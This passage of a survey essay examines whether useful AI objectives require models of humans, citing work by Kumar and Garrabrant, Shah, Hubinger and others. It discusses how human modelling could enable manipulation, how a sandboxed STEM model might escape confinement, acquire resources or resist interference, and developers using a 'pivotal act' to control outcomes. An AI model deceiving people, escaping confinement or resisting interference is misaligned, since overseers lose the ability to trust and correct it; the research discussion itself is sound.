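# Does Every Useful AI Objective Need a Model of Humans?

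## What the objection says and what counts as a model of humans

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of its methods rely on information from people, who rate a system's answers, demonstrate a task, or make choices from which a program infers what they want. A minority of researchers wants to explore systems that do useful work while predicting as little as possible about people. The main objection is that nothing can be useful to people unless something about people has gone into it, so trying to keep human modelling out only moves it elsewhere. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what "a model of humans" means, and people on both sides have used the phrase in different senses.

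*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the reference point for the debate. The post is about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Human values are hard to write down, so a lot of safety research has a system learn a model of them from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call any such model a human model. They also count models that predict or imitate other parts of human thought and behaviour, even if nobody built them to capture preferences. Their example is a machine-learning model that predicts with high accuracy whether people would say yes or no to the description of an outcome.

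The post distinguishes people's actual preferences from procedures for evaluating them. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures are stand-ins, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and little time. A human model is always a stand-in, because it predicts a verdict that can be mistaken. For example, residents can approve the plan for a new metro and regret it once the trains run. *Preferences*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, divides preferences into stated preferences, which people express; revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices; and idealised preferences, which people would hold with perfect information and judgement. Only idealised preferences are close to what Kumar and Garrabrant mean by "actual".

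*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that reward functions can represent human preferences and that preferences adequately represent human values. It also stresses that people construct their preferences. If they do so partly while answering a question, there may be no finished preference behind the answer for a model to miss. Even then, a weaker distinction would remain, because people revise their verdicts when they learn more, and a system trained to fit the early verdict may not satisfy the later one.

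In their 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid human models, first, because a person's check on a system's output is less useful when the system has a model of what that person will approve. They also expect the worst results of a programming error to be more severe in a system that holds detailed information about people. Finally, they consider modelling close to manipulation "in design space", since a system that can predict someone's mistakes and reactions needs little more to exploit them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a recent version of this last worry, calling theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, "dual-use" because a system needs it both to care about people's preferences in themselves and to deceive people. Kumar and Garrabrant call for more practical work on approaches that do without human models, but they do not ask the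 field to abandon such models, and they describe their own arguments as less than decisive.

### Objectives, rewards and reward models

An objective is whatever engineers build or train a system to achieve, such as a score, a reward, a specification or an instruction. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system produces an action or an answer, a rule called the reward function gives that output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to make outputs with high numbers more likely. This repeats, often millions of times. For chess, an engineer can write the reward function in one line: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.

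No step in this cycle uses the engineer's reasons for choosing the rule. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that a formal specification could match human intentions poorly. His example is a system tasked with curing cancer by discovering a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. That goal alone allows processes that no patient would accept, and each condition an engineer adds to exclude one of them encodes something about what patients want.

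Nobody has a one-line rule for "a helpful answer". Developers of chatbots therefore often learn the rule from people, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Filan (2024), in *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, describes as one of the main ways that makers of large language models align them. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r such that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose. In the most common version,

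P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split, and if A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that A wins about 88 per cent of the time. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly, and the reward model can score far more answers than people could read. The reward model fits Kumar and Garrabrant's description of a human model almost word for word, since its whole function is to predict approval. It is also only as good as the human judgements it learned from, and *Preferences* notes that human feedback becomes infeasible once tasks are too complex for people to judge.

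### The objection as an argument

In its strongest form the objection is a short argument that relies on no particular technology.

1. A useful system is useful to someone. What counts as useful depends on what that person wants or needs.
2. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and few of them are useful. Something has to single those few out.
3. Whatever singles them out carries information about people: a formula, a reward that an engineer wrote by hand, a set of ratings, or the bare decision to work on one task and not another.
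4. So a designer who removes human modelling from one part of the objective has only relocated it to another.

Much of this is already in the 2019 post, in a section on why avoiding human models is difficult. A system that models people can use those models as a direct source of information about useful behaviour. A system without them needs some other source, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious what that would be. They give the example of a system that proves theorems or manufactures objects with atomic precision. Both tasks are well specified and independent of people, but it is unclear how anyone would use such a system to bring about a better future.

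Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that tasks contain information about where they came from. A mass transit system is for human passengers, so a designer can hardly state the problem without describing people, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Explicit specifications are also fragile. They tend to leave out things that people care about, which is one reason researchers moved towards indirect methods, and Kumar and Garrabrant see no current way to automate the step from a vaguely defined task to a correct specification without modelling humans. Their last difficulty is that the best-performing method available for some kinds of work may be to copy parts of human cognition, and the copy may include information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

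Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued the point more strongly in comments on the post. He put the argument in terms of bits, the number of yes-or-no facts needed to pick one behaviour out of all the possible ones. In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Shah, by then at DeepMind, said again that whatever one builds, "you need some information about human preferences" to get a system to do something one likes (transcript in Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on formal definitions of safe behaviour, holds that even asking for a "low-impact" AI requires drawing on some part of human values.

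Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Premise 3 is also true but easy to overstate. It guarantees that some human information enters the objective, but not how much or in what form. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof without any reference to people, and the human contribution to a theorem-proving objective may be only the choice of theorems. The conclusion, however, is about models of people, which are different from facts about them.

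In the transit case, an engineer who knows that elderly passengers dislike long walks can relocate the modelling by writing into the specification that every home must lie within 500 metres of a stop. The engineer has done some human modelling, but the system receives a number that it can satisfy without representing age, fatigue or passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for this kind of relocation when they say that avoidance requires people, or systems that do not model people, to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. The engineer may have picked the wrong number, and a written error can do as much damage as a learned one, but a person, not the machine, has done the modelling, as intended.

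### Three things that "a model of humans" can mean

The claim that every useful objective requires a model of humans has three readings, and they differ in strength.

- **Human information in the objective:** some fact about what people want, accept or do helps to fix the objective. The 500 metres is such a fact, and so is the decision to plan a transit system.
- **A human model in the objective:** some part of the objective predicts human judgement or behaviour, as a reward model does.
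- **A human model in the system:** the trained system itself holds knowledge of people that it can use, whatever its objective refers to.

A chess program that learns by playing against itself, with the one-line reward given above, fits only the weakest of these definitions. Its objective contains human information because people invented the game, fixed its rules and chose it as a task. That information fits on a page or two that anyone can read, and no part of the objective predicts what a person will do. The program has played only against itself, so it has had no occasion to learn how people play, let alone how to mislead them. Garrabrant makes the same point about Go in the Bensinger transcript.

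A protein-structure predictor is a stronger example than chess, because a sceptic may fairly reply that a game is not useful in the sense that matters. The predictor takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and outputs the positions of the atoms, and its training penalises the distance between those positions and the ones that laboratories have measured. Physical facts determine which answer is right. Human information enters through the choice of task, since people want these structures partly to understand diseases and design drugs, and through smaller choices such as which proteins laboratories measured and how heavily the penalty weighs each kind of error. The objective contains no model of human judgement, and the training data contain little from which the system could build one. When Garrabrant wondered whether a system could do superhuman scientific work without humans in the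 process, Shah answered that it almost certainly could and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure predictor. Shah would still bet against training a system to reason well about science and engineering in general without humans in the process, because learning from people how to reason looks much easier.

All three readings apply to a chatbot trained on ratings. The ratings are human information, the reward model is a human model in the objective, and the chatbot knows a great deal about people because its developers first trained it on a huge amount of human-written text. That knowledge does not depend on the ratings. Suppose the developers discard the reward model and reward only correct answers to arithmetic problems, which a short program can check. The objective no longer contains a human model, but the chatbot still has most of what it learned about people from the text. *Towards Safety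 Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) examines threats related to this sort of knowledge, which arise when a language model identifies a user or a service provider and infers that party's abilities, preferences and conventions.

An objective can also contain a model of humans even if the system trained on it does not. For example, a small controller for a simulated robot might train against a reward model that predicts which way of walking people like to watch. The controller itself may hold little more than a mapping from joint positions to forces.

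The four-step argument proves that the objective contains information about humans, but Kumar and Garrabrant worry about the two stronger readings. Approval can corrupt an audit when a system has learned to predict that approval, and a system needs usable knowledge of people to manipulate them. Their post sometimes blurs the distinction between these readings and the weaker one by stating the danger in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. By that measure, even a puzzle solver shares a little information with the people who set the puzzles. Garrabrant backed away from this in 2021, saying that he did not mean mutual information as the test of whether a system models humans and that the right concept might not exist yet.

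He had also changed his main reason for avoiding models of humans. He now argued that an overseer who looks inside a system is more likely to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. That reason concerns what the trained system knows, so a few written facts about walking distances do not affect it.

The objection therefore also needs the premise that a useful objective requires so much human information, or information of such a kind, that only a system that models people can supply it or act on it. This premise is plausible for a chatbot but looks false for a protein-structure predictor. Most of the work people want from AI lies somewhere between the two, and whether the premise holds there depends on the objective.

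Anyone who wants to write an objective with as little human modelling as possible, or to judge a claim to have done so, first has to ask how much the objective must convey about people for the system to be useful. The next step is to choose the task, because some tasks need far less of this information than others. The designer then has to state the task, either as a hand-written reward or as a formal specification that a machine can check, and find out whether the statement means what they intended. Limits on harmful behaviour raise the same difficulty, since they have to define harm. Some human information will still remain, and the designer must decide whether to write it down or let a model learn it. The last thing to consider is the trained system, which may have learned about people from its data even though its objective never mentions them.

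## How much a useful objective must say about people

Shah argued in 2019, in comments on *Thoughts on Human Models*, that keeping human models out of a system limits how useful it can be. Each bit of information about what its designers want halves the set of possible behaviours or goals for the system. In Shah's view, the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits about what people want, interpret them correctly and behave reasonably where they are still uncertain. A system with that much information understands people very well, so it can model them whether or not anyone designed a part of it for that purpose. Designers who want to avoid the dangers of human models must therefore accept fewer bits, which will limit the system's performance in some domains. Shah compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which he thought ran mostly on rules, with Samantha, the AI companion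 in the film *Her*.

Suppose a city has 1,024 possible plans for its bus network and residents would accept 4 of them. Picking out those 4 takes log₂(1,024 / 4) = 8 bits, because eight halvings reduce 1,024 to 4. Suppose also that a safety rule against demolishing occupied homes removes three quarters of the plans and keeps all 4 acceptable ones. The rule leaves 256 plans, so it supplies 2 of the 8 bits, and log₂(256 / 4) = 6 bits remain. A system that knows only the rule and picks at random has a 1 in 64 chance of choosing an acceptable plan. Shah thinks most proposals that appear to avoid human models are like this rule, because they argue for safety and don't address usefulness.

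Interpreting the bits correctly matters as much as how many there are. Shah counts the preference for low-impact plans, other things being equal, as a small number of bits. He worried that an impact measure (a penalty for changing the world too much) strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would result in a system that never does anything, because it would treat a few bits as if they settled the whole choice. In the bus example, the safety rule permits a plan with no buses, and a system with no other objective has no reason to reject it. Shah was more hopeful about systems that learn from the present state of the world. If traders have kept a market street free of traffic for decades, residents would probably object to a bus lane through it. This evidence supplies more bits because it helps separate good changes from bad ones, and the system can weigh it without treating it as a final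 answer.

### Bits in the objective and knowledge in the system

Shah's argument infers an understanding of people from information about what they want, but the bus example shows that a system can have the information without the understanding. A planner could supply the 6 missing bits as six written conditions, like the 500-metre limit on walks to a stop. If each condition halves the remaining plans and keeps the 4 good ones, the system has all 8 bits but still no model of the residents.

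The argument that a useful objective needs a model of humans is more convincing when the objective must contain many bits of information about people. An assistant that answers any question from anyone would need an enormous list of conditions, many of which would vary with the person and the occasion. Nobody could write or check that list. A model that predicts people holds the same information much more compactly, so training will tend to produce one. This argument is about efficiency, though, and it gives no fixed number of bits above which a human model becomes unavoidable.

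Shah's count also includes information that is not about people. Picking the correct shape of a protein from 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits, but laboratory measurements can supply all 10. The claim that the most useful systems hold the most bits about human wishes therefore applies better to two systems that do the same job for the same people than to a protein predictor and a personal assistant. By 2021 Shah was saying that how much a system models humans depends on its task more than anything else.

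The number of bits designers must supply also depends on what the system already knows. The figure of 8 bits assumes the system starts with no preference among the 1,024 plans. In general, the number is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the system would choose an acceptable plan without being told more. If p is 1/2, designers need to supply only one bit, because the system already has the other 7.

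Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured something similar in language models. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. They then define it again for programs that can use a given model's weights (its learned parameters). The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. No procedure can compute the shortest program, so the researchers constructed short ones, whose lengths are upper bounds on the complexity. They tested three openly available models on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. After pre-training alone, the first and longest stage of training, the best performance typically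 required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training, in which developers then adapt the model for use, shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude.

A short objective is poor evidence that it depends on little information about people. The instruction "answer as a considerate doctor would" takes fewer than 50 bytes, but it works only on a system that already knows how considerate doctors behave. Someone who claims to have written an objective with few bits about people should count the bits needed by a system that starts out knowing nothing about people. The results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not give that count, because their measure covers everything a task requires, including arithmetic and grammar, and does not separate out the information about human wishes.

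### Helping people whose goals are unknown

In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, Grietzer (2024) disputes that a beneficial system must first learn what people value. People can be respectful and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about or what their life plans are. Grietzer calls this an informal proof that safe and beneficial behaviour does not require exhaustive knowledge of someone's values. Grietzer adds that such knowledge would not be sufficient either, since a system can understand what people value without being motivated by it.

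The example works well against the idea that helping someone requires a complete list of their values, but less well against Shah's view, because friends know a great deal about people in general. Someone who brings soup to a sick neighbour may know nothing about the neighbour's ambitions, but still knows that illness makes cooking hard and that some people dislike accepting help.

Researchers have tried to define this kind of help precisely using "empowerment", which is roughly a person's ability to reach many different situations. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never leaves. An assistant that maximises a user's empowerment tries to keep as many situations as possible within the user's reach, without having to work out which of them the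 user wants.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward for the person, provided the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best, and that a single number sets how reliably they do so. The average is taken over many reward functions that a person might have, so someone with unusual wishes could still be badly served. An assistant that knew the person's goal could often do better, for example by fetching the coat instead of unlocking every cupboard as an empowering assistant would.

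Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the goals that the person could attain. They give it in bits:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum runs over all the goals g the person might have, and C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g, discounted for delay. The exponent 2 is the value they suggest for a parameter that must be greater than 1. Ignoring the discount, someone who is sure to attain whichever of 8 goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, the sum would be 8 × 0.5² = 2 and the person would have 1 bit, the same as someone with 2 certain options. The AI system never forms a belief about which goal the person has.

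The objective still depends on a detailed model of how people act, even though it contains no information about a particular person's goals. To calculate C(g), the system has to predict what the person would do if they had goal g, so Heitzig and Potham assume that it has a model of human behaviour. The model can account for people's limited rationality, their expectations of others and the social norms they follow. For example, whether fitting a keypad to a door increases anyone's power depends on whether the people who use the door can work the keypad, so the system needs to know what mistakes they are likely to make. Because the system has such a model, Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation still applies.

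Other information about people comes from written conditions. Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from stated conditions, some of which are value judgements. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement until the two are equal. Readers can dispute a condition like this before anyone builds the system. How power is combined across people also matters because helping one person can reduce another's power, as the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* indicates.

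Whether such an objective would be useful enough is still an open question. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an objective that ignores people's actual goals can be both safe and useful. They analyse simplified situations and leave experiments to a companion paper. Kumar and Garrabrant's doubt about whether a theorem prover would lead to a better future applies here too, because people with more power can still use it badly or against one another.

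### Feedback on results and feedback on process

In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah changed his mind about how human information gets into training. Feedback on results scores what a system produces, while feedback on process scores the steps it took. For a transistor design, a simulator can give feedback on results by measuring the transistor's switching speed and power use, and people contribute almost nothing to that feedback beyond choosing what to measure. If an engineer instead reads the system's reasoning and marks each step as sensible or not, the marks also carry information about how engineers think and what persuades them.

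Shah and Garrabrant were discussing iterated amplification, a training method proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People break a hard question into easier ones, AI helpers answer those, and a new system learns to reproduce the work of the whole group. The new system then serves as the helper in the next round. Shah first argued that a system trained this way to do physics need not learn much about humans. Garrabrant replied that the people involved also oversee the reasoning, and that this oversight brings in much of what is distinctively human even when the task does not. Shah accepted this for physics-like tasks, and later said he had not appreciated the point at first and had been making a stronger claim.

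He suggested that process feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by about ten, but add only about 1 per cent in sales or marketing. He said he had made up the ten, and the 1 per cent has no more evidence behind it. Both figures are relative to what the system already has, so the smaller percentage could still be the larger addition. If a physics system started with 10 bits about people and a marketing system with 100,000, process feedback would add 90 bits to the first and 1,000 to the second. Garrabrant thought even a small proportional increase might bring a system closer to manipulation.

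Designers could avoid the extra information by scoring only results, but the system would then have to discover how to reason by itself, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolution. People might find the resulting reasoning alien and hard to follow. He regarded this as a different kind of risk from training on human judgements, and he was not sure which was greater.

Results-only training would also remove much of what attracts researchers to iterated amplification and to debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Shah said that without process feedback, debate would be a two-player game like those DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing itself. *Thoughts on Human Models* had suggested that some technical results from these methods might carry over if the feedback came from a purely algorithmic source instead of humans. That may be true, but the source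 would need a way to judge reasoning, and nobody in the conversation claimed to have one.

### Well-intentioned aliens

Process feedback has to carry information about humans only if good reasoning has no core that is independent of them. Shah agreed only on that condition, and he treated whether it holds as an empirical question. Garrabrant could imagine that people have access to a general method of making decisions that they cannot write down as code. Their feedback could then pass on the method while conveying little about themselves, but he did not know whether such a method exists.

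Garrabrant claimed that iterated amplification, if it works as intended, should work as well or almost as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the humans. The humans' role is to break problems into parts, and he saw nothing specifically human in that skill. In the discussion afterwards, Donald Hobson argued that the humans also supply values so obvious that nobody mentions them. For example, people asked to put two strawberries on a plate will find a way that does not destroy the world. Garrabrant agreed that this is part of their role, but said that the process needs only the basics of human values from them and that the rest comes from whoever uses the finished system.

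Hobson also pointed out that aliens would not understand English, which a system trained on humans learns from those humans. Garrabrant answered that in physics, no part of the process is meant to bring in human values. A social problem would require facts about society, and he wanted those supplied separately from the skill of breaking problems up. Hobson replied that the humans would then have to pretend to know nothing about society except what someone had given them on paper. Garrabrant conceded that the social case was more complicated. He suggested having aliens break up all the problems and humans only answer questions about social facts, but said he might be wrong.

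The claim is plausible for physics, though "well-intentioned" assumes part of what is in dispute. Aliens who mean well still have to know what humans would count as harm, which is some of the information the thought experiment was meant to remove. In practice, humans will give the feedback. Hobson had said earlier in the discussion that even people solving equations will reveal things about themselves through side channels. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but hoped a system could do valuable work before the leak became a problem.

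### What it costs to give up performance

Shah also made a strategic argument in his 2019 comments. He thought building AI systems without human models was probably technically feasible. But if such systems are less useful, developers who build them will fall behind those who use human models. Avoiding human models therefore helps only if nobody builds the most useful systems before researchers have solved the problems with human models.

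Shah saw two ways that could happen. Strong global coordination could keep everyone from building the more dangerous systems. Or a single developer, or a group with shared aims, could gain a sudden lead and use its system for a "pivotal act", an action decisive enough to let it control what happens next. It could then decline to build the most useful systems and stop others from building them. Research on avoiding human models would matter most before the pivotal act, when the developer would have to carry out its plan with a system that could not consider how society might respond. People would have to make the plan, and the system could contribute only narrow powers such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, though he said he had no strong argument beyond intuition. He concluded that anyone who wants to avoid human models would do better to work out how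 to bring about one of these futures.

The approach works only if a very capable system can solve physics problems without modelling humans, such a system is safer, and its work is enough to prevent a catastrophe. In 2021, Garrabrant thought this combination likely enough to deserve a lot of attention, but he did not claim that the approach would probably succeed. When pressed for an example, he mentioned brain-scanning technology but admitted that he had no good story based on physics as it is. Joe Collman, another participant, objected that even a developer who gained great power from new technology would still have to make later AI systems safe.

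Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each of the three claims, but he and Garrabrant disagreed more about human oversight of systems that do model people. Shah thought such oversight was likely to work, and guessed that a plan based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as one that avoids modeling people. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every approach, so he wanted researchers to keep working on several with different risks. If Shah's guess is right, it is a good reason to put most of the effort into oversight. It does not show that the first few researchers to work on avoiding human models would be wasting their time, and Shah agreed in 2019 that the area was neglected.

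The strategic argument also depends on how much performance a developer must give up by avoiding human modelling. *Thoughts on Human Models* treats human modelling as something to do very well or not at all, and a developer who avoids it completely loses every task that depends on knowing people. Shah preferred to see it as a matter of degree, where a developer could accept a little human information and keep much of the performance. In protein-structure prediction there may be nothing to give up, because a rival who added a model of human approval would gain no accuracy from it.

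## Choosing a task that needs little knowledge of people

A designer largely determines how much a system will model humans by choosing its task, before writing any objective. In 2021, Shah made this point by imagining a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans, on which the task matters much more than the source of the feedback. If he is right, a physics system that learns from human judgements could score lower than a marketing system that learns from sales figures, even though sales can be counted without anyone's opinion.

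One rough way to place a task on this scale is to ask whether its correct answer would change if people had different wants and habits but the rest of the world stayed the same.

| Task | What makes an answer correct | What people contribute | Would the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | The rules | The rules and the choice of game | No |
| Theorem proving | Logic, which a program can check | The theorem and its formal statement | No |
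| Protein structure | Physics, which laboratories measure | Which proteins to measure, how to weigh errors | No |
| City transit | Geography and cost, but also where passengers go and what they put up with | Travel habits, budgets, the price of a minute's wait | In large part |
| Marketing | Whether people buy | Nearly everything | Yes |

The first three tasks require almost the same amount of knowledge about people, and differ mainly in how many human choices are involved beyond the answer itself. A small change in wording can make a task require more of this knowledge and move it down the table. A proof checker will accept any valid proof, which is enough if the formal statement matches what its writers meant, but writing a proof that students find clear requires knowing how students think. Similarly, predicting a protein's shape requires no knowledge of patients, while designing a medicine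 that patients will keep taking requires a good deal.

Shah agreed with Garrabrant that some tasks give a system more incentive than others to model people. He thought it plausible, though he wasn't confident, that nobody should build AI systems for those tasks, because they are so close to manipulation. Marketing is an obvious candidate.

### A transit system without passengers

The designer of the transit system in *Thoughts on Human Models* could try to leave people out by asking for a network that connects every district with the least track. The solution has only one route between any two districts, so passengers may have to cross the whole city to reach the next suburb, and a single breakdown cuts the network in two. This plan meets the request as stated. To rule it out, the designer has to add the number of trips between each pair of districts, a penalty for each minute of waiting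 and a limit on crowding, all of which depend on facts about passengers.

Once written down, those numbers work like the 500-metre limit on walks to a stop. They are harder to supply than measurements of proteins, though, because people react to the plan. They move house to be near a new station or switch from driving to taking the train, which makes the table of trips out of date. The designer can accept a network that suits last year's trips, or add a rule that predicts how trips will change. Even a one-line rule, such as a 3 per cent fall in trips for every extra minute of travel, puts a small model of humans in the objective.

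### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan that stays near the top of the table, called STEM AI after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a powerful model only on abstract problems in these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it reasons only about the permitted problems in its "sandbox". Hubinger, then at MIRI, proposed this because of the same worry about manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant had.

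Hubinger judges each proposal by two questions about alignment and two about competitiveness. One of the alignment questions, outer alignment, is whether people would like a system that really pursued its training objective. Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails this test, because the best possible problem solver would have reasons to acquire resources and resist interference whatever problems it was solving, which would set it against people. A task can therefore be dangerous even if it contains nothing about people.

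Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. The hope for STEM AI is that a model confined to its sandbox never arrives at the dangerous strategies. Hubinger points out that confinement is not enough, because a model that considers only permitted problems could still build another model that considers other things. Developers would have to prevent the model from searching for ways to reach goals at all, or ensure that it evaluates each output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. Hubinger expects either condition to be easier to enforce without human modelling, since a model that represents agents such as people is more likely to become agent-like itself.

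Whether this approach is competitive depends partly on the cost of training, which depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. The finished system could do only part of the work people want from advanced AI, but that part might still be very valuable. Work on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring large economic gains and help cure major illnesses. The gains might even give the developer enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI.

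STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that Hubinger says could not be used for alignment work. Its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI system with humans requires thinking about them. It could therefore speed up technology, including AI development, without making later AI systems safer. Hubinger suggests concentrating on applications that might help alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), but is unsure whether this would work. The objection seems slightly too strong, since some alignment research is ordinary mathematics, such as proving a limit on what a given network can output. A STEM AI could do that part, though people would still have to decide which limits were worth proving.

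No large system has followed the plan as Hubinger described it. AlphaFold, which did not learn from human text, comes closest, but it does only one job. The leading general systems for mathematics and science in 2026 are language models, and *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) notes that pre-training on internet text has driven their progress. These models can work on problems that do not depend on humans, but they have already learned a great deal about people.

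### Agents that look for novelty

Even when neither the task nor the objective mentions people, the training environment may carry their preferences. An experiment from 2018 is still the clearest demonstration. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them games for the old Atari console, and never gave them the score. The only reward was for surprise:

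reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the agent's action and φ is a network that turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers. A second network, f, predicts that list for the next screen. The reward is the size of f's error, so the agent gets more reward in situations that f has not yet learned to predict.

The agents often scored well anyway. With one way of computing φ, they outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and with φ fixed at random values, in 70%. An agent can beat random play and still play badly, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained for longer and with more computation reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

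Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because people designed the games. A good designer sets up a game so that players keep seeing new things as they progress. In *Breakout*, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent can already predict, so an agent seeking surprise tries to stay alive. The designers' idea of good play therefore influences the agent even though it isn't part of the agent's objective.

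Burda and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, and some of their results limit it. In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the agents could do worse than random play. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, but it was free to walk in any direction, while the usual score for that task counts only progress along a track. Novelty was enough to produce movement, but it gave the robot no information about where people wanted it to go. The researchers also put an agent in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. Trained on that reward alone, the agent never found the goal. When they added the reward for surprise, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The reward at the goal specified the destination with very little information from people, and the reward for surprise helped the agent get there.

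A less obvious source of human information is the signal that games usually send the learning program when a round ends. Burda and colleagues removed it because it can reveal what the score rewards. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough for a high score. Anyone who claims that an objective contains no human information should therefore check the signals around it as well as its formula.

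The same objective can fail in an environment with a less helpful layout. When the researchers put a television in the maze and let the agent change its channels at random, learning slowed drastically, because random pictures never become predictable. The agent had succeeded elsewhere partly because people had built environments where surprise and progress go together.

### The unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise version of learning from the present state of the world, as with the market street that traders kept free of traffic. In its example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it should not break the vase on the way. The robot can still work this out. Alice has been using the room for some time and the vase is unbroken, so she has probably been taking care to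 avoid it.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances Alice had to break the vase. Suppose she has crossed the room 10 times, and half of the shortest routes go through the vase. If she didn't care about it and picked among those routes at random, the chance that it survived would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive. The unbroken vase therefore favours the explanation that she cares by about 1,000 to 1, or roughly 10 bits of evidence.

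The algorithm does this calculation for many possible reward functions. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions by Alice that would have left the room as the robot finds it. It then picks the reward function that makes the room's current state most likely. Finally, it adds this inferred reward to the one Alice stated, with a weight that the researchers tune.

In small grid-like simulations, the robot went round the vase. It also inferred a task that nobody had given it. Its stated reward was zero, but when it saw a basket with two apples in it near some apple trees, it harvested more apples. A simple penalty for changing the room also protected the vase without any model of Alice, because the room was already arranged as she liked. Under the same penalty, however, the robot left the apples on the trees.

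The method misses preferences that Alice's behaviour never revealed. When Shah and colleagues put the vase far from any route she would have taken, and told the robot where she had started, the robot broke it. They also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the method would not infer that preference. Their work relied on conditions that no real house meets, including hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the environment works.

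Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. The original algorithm had to simulate every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks to work backwards from the present state to the actions that probably led there. With this method, they could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single state. But that state came from an optimal policy for the skill, so it was tidier evidence than a real home would provide. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as one kind of human feedback, alongside deliberate rewards and punishments. If people have left a carpet untrodden, they have in effect chosen that state over the others they could have produced.

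This is good evidence that information about people is present even where nobody has provided feedback, but weaker evidence that every objective contains it. To infer Alice's wishes from the room, the algorithm assumes that she usually picks better actions over worse ones, which is a built-in model of human behaviour. A robot with only the stated reward walked through the vase, even though the room held the same 10 bits, because its designers hadn't given it a way to extract them.

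### A model that sets its own problems

Designers might reduce their influence further by letting the system choose its own tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with programming problems in *Absolute Zero*. One language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, it predicts what a given program will output for a given input, finds an input that makes a program produce a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer, so no person or model of a person judges it.

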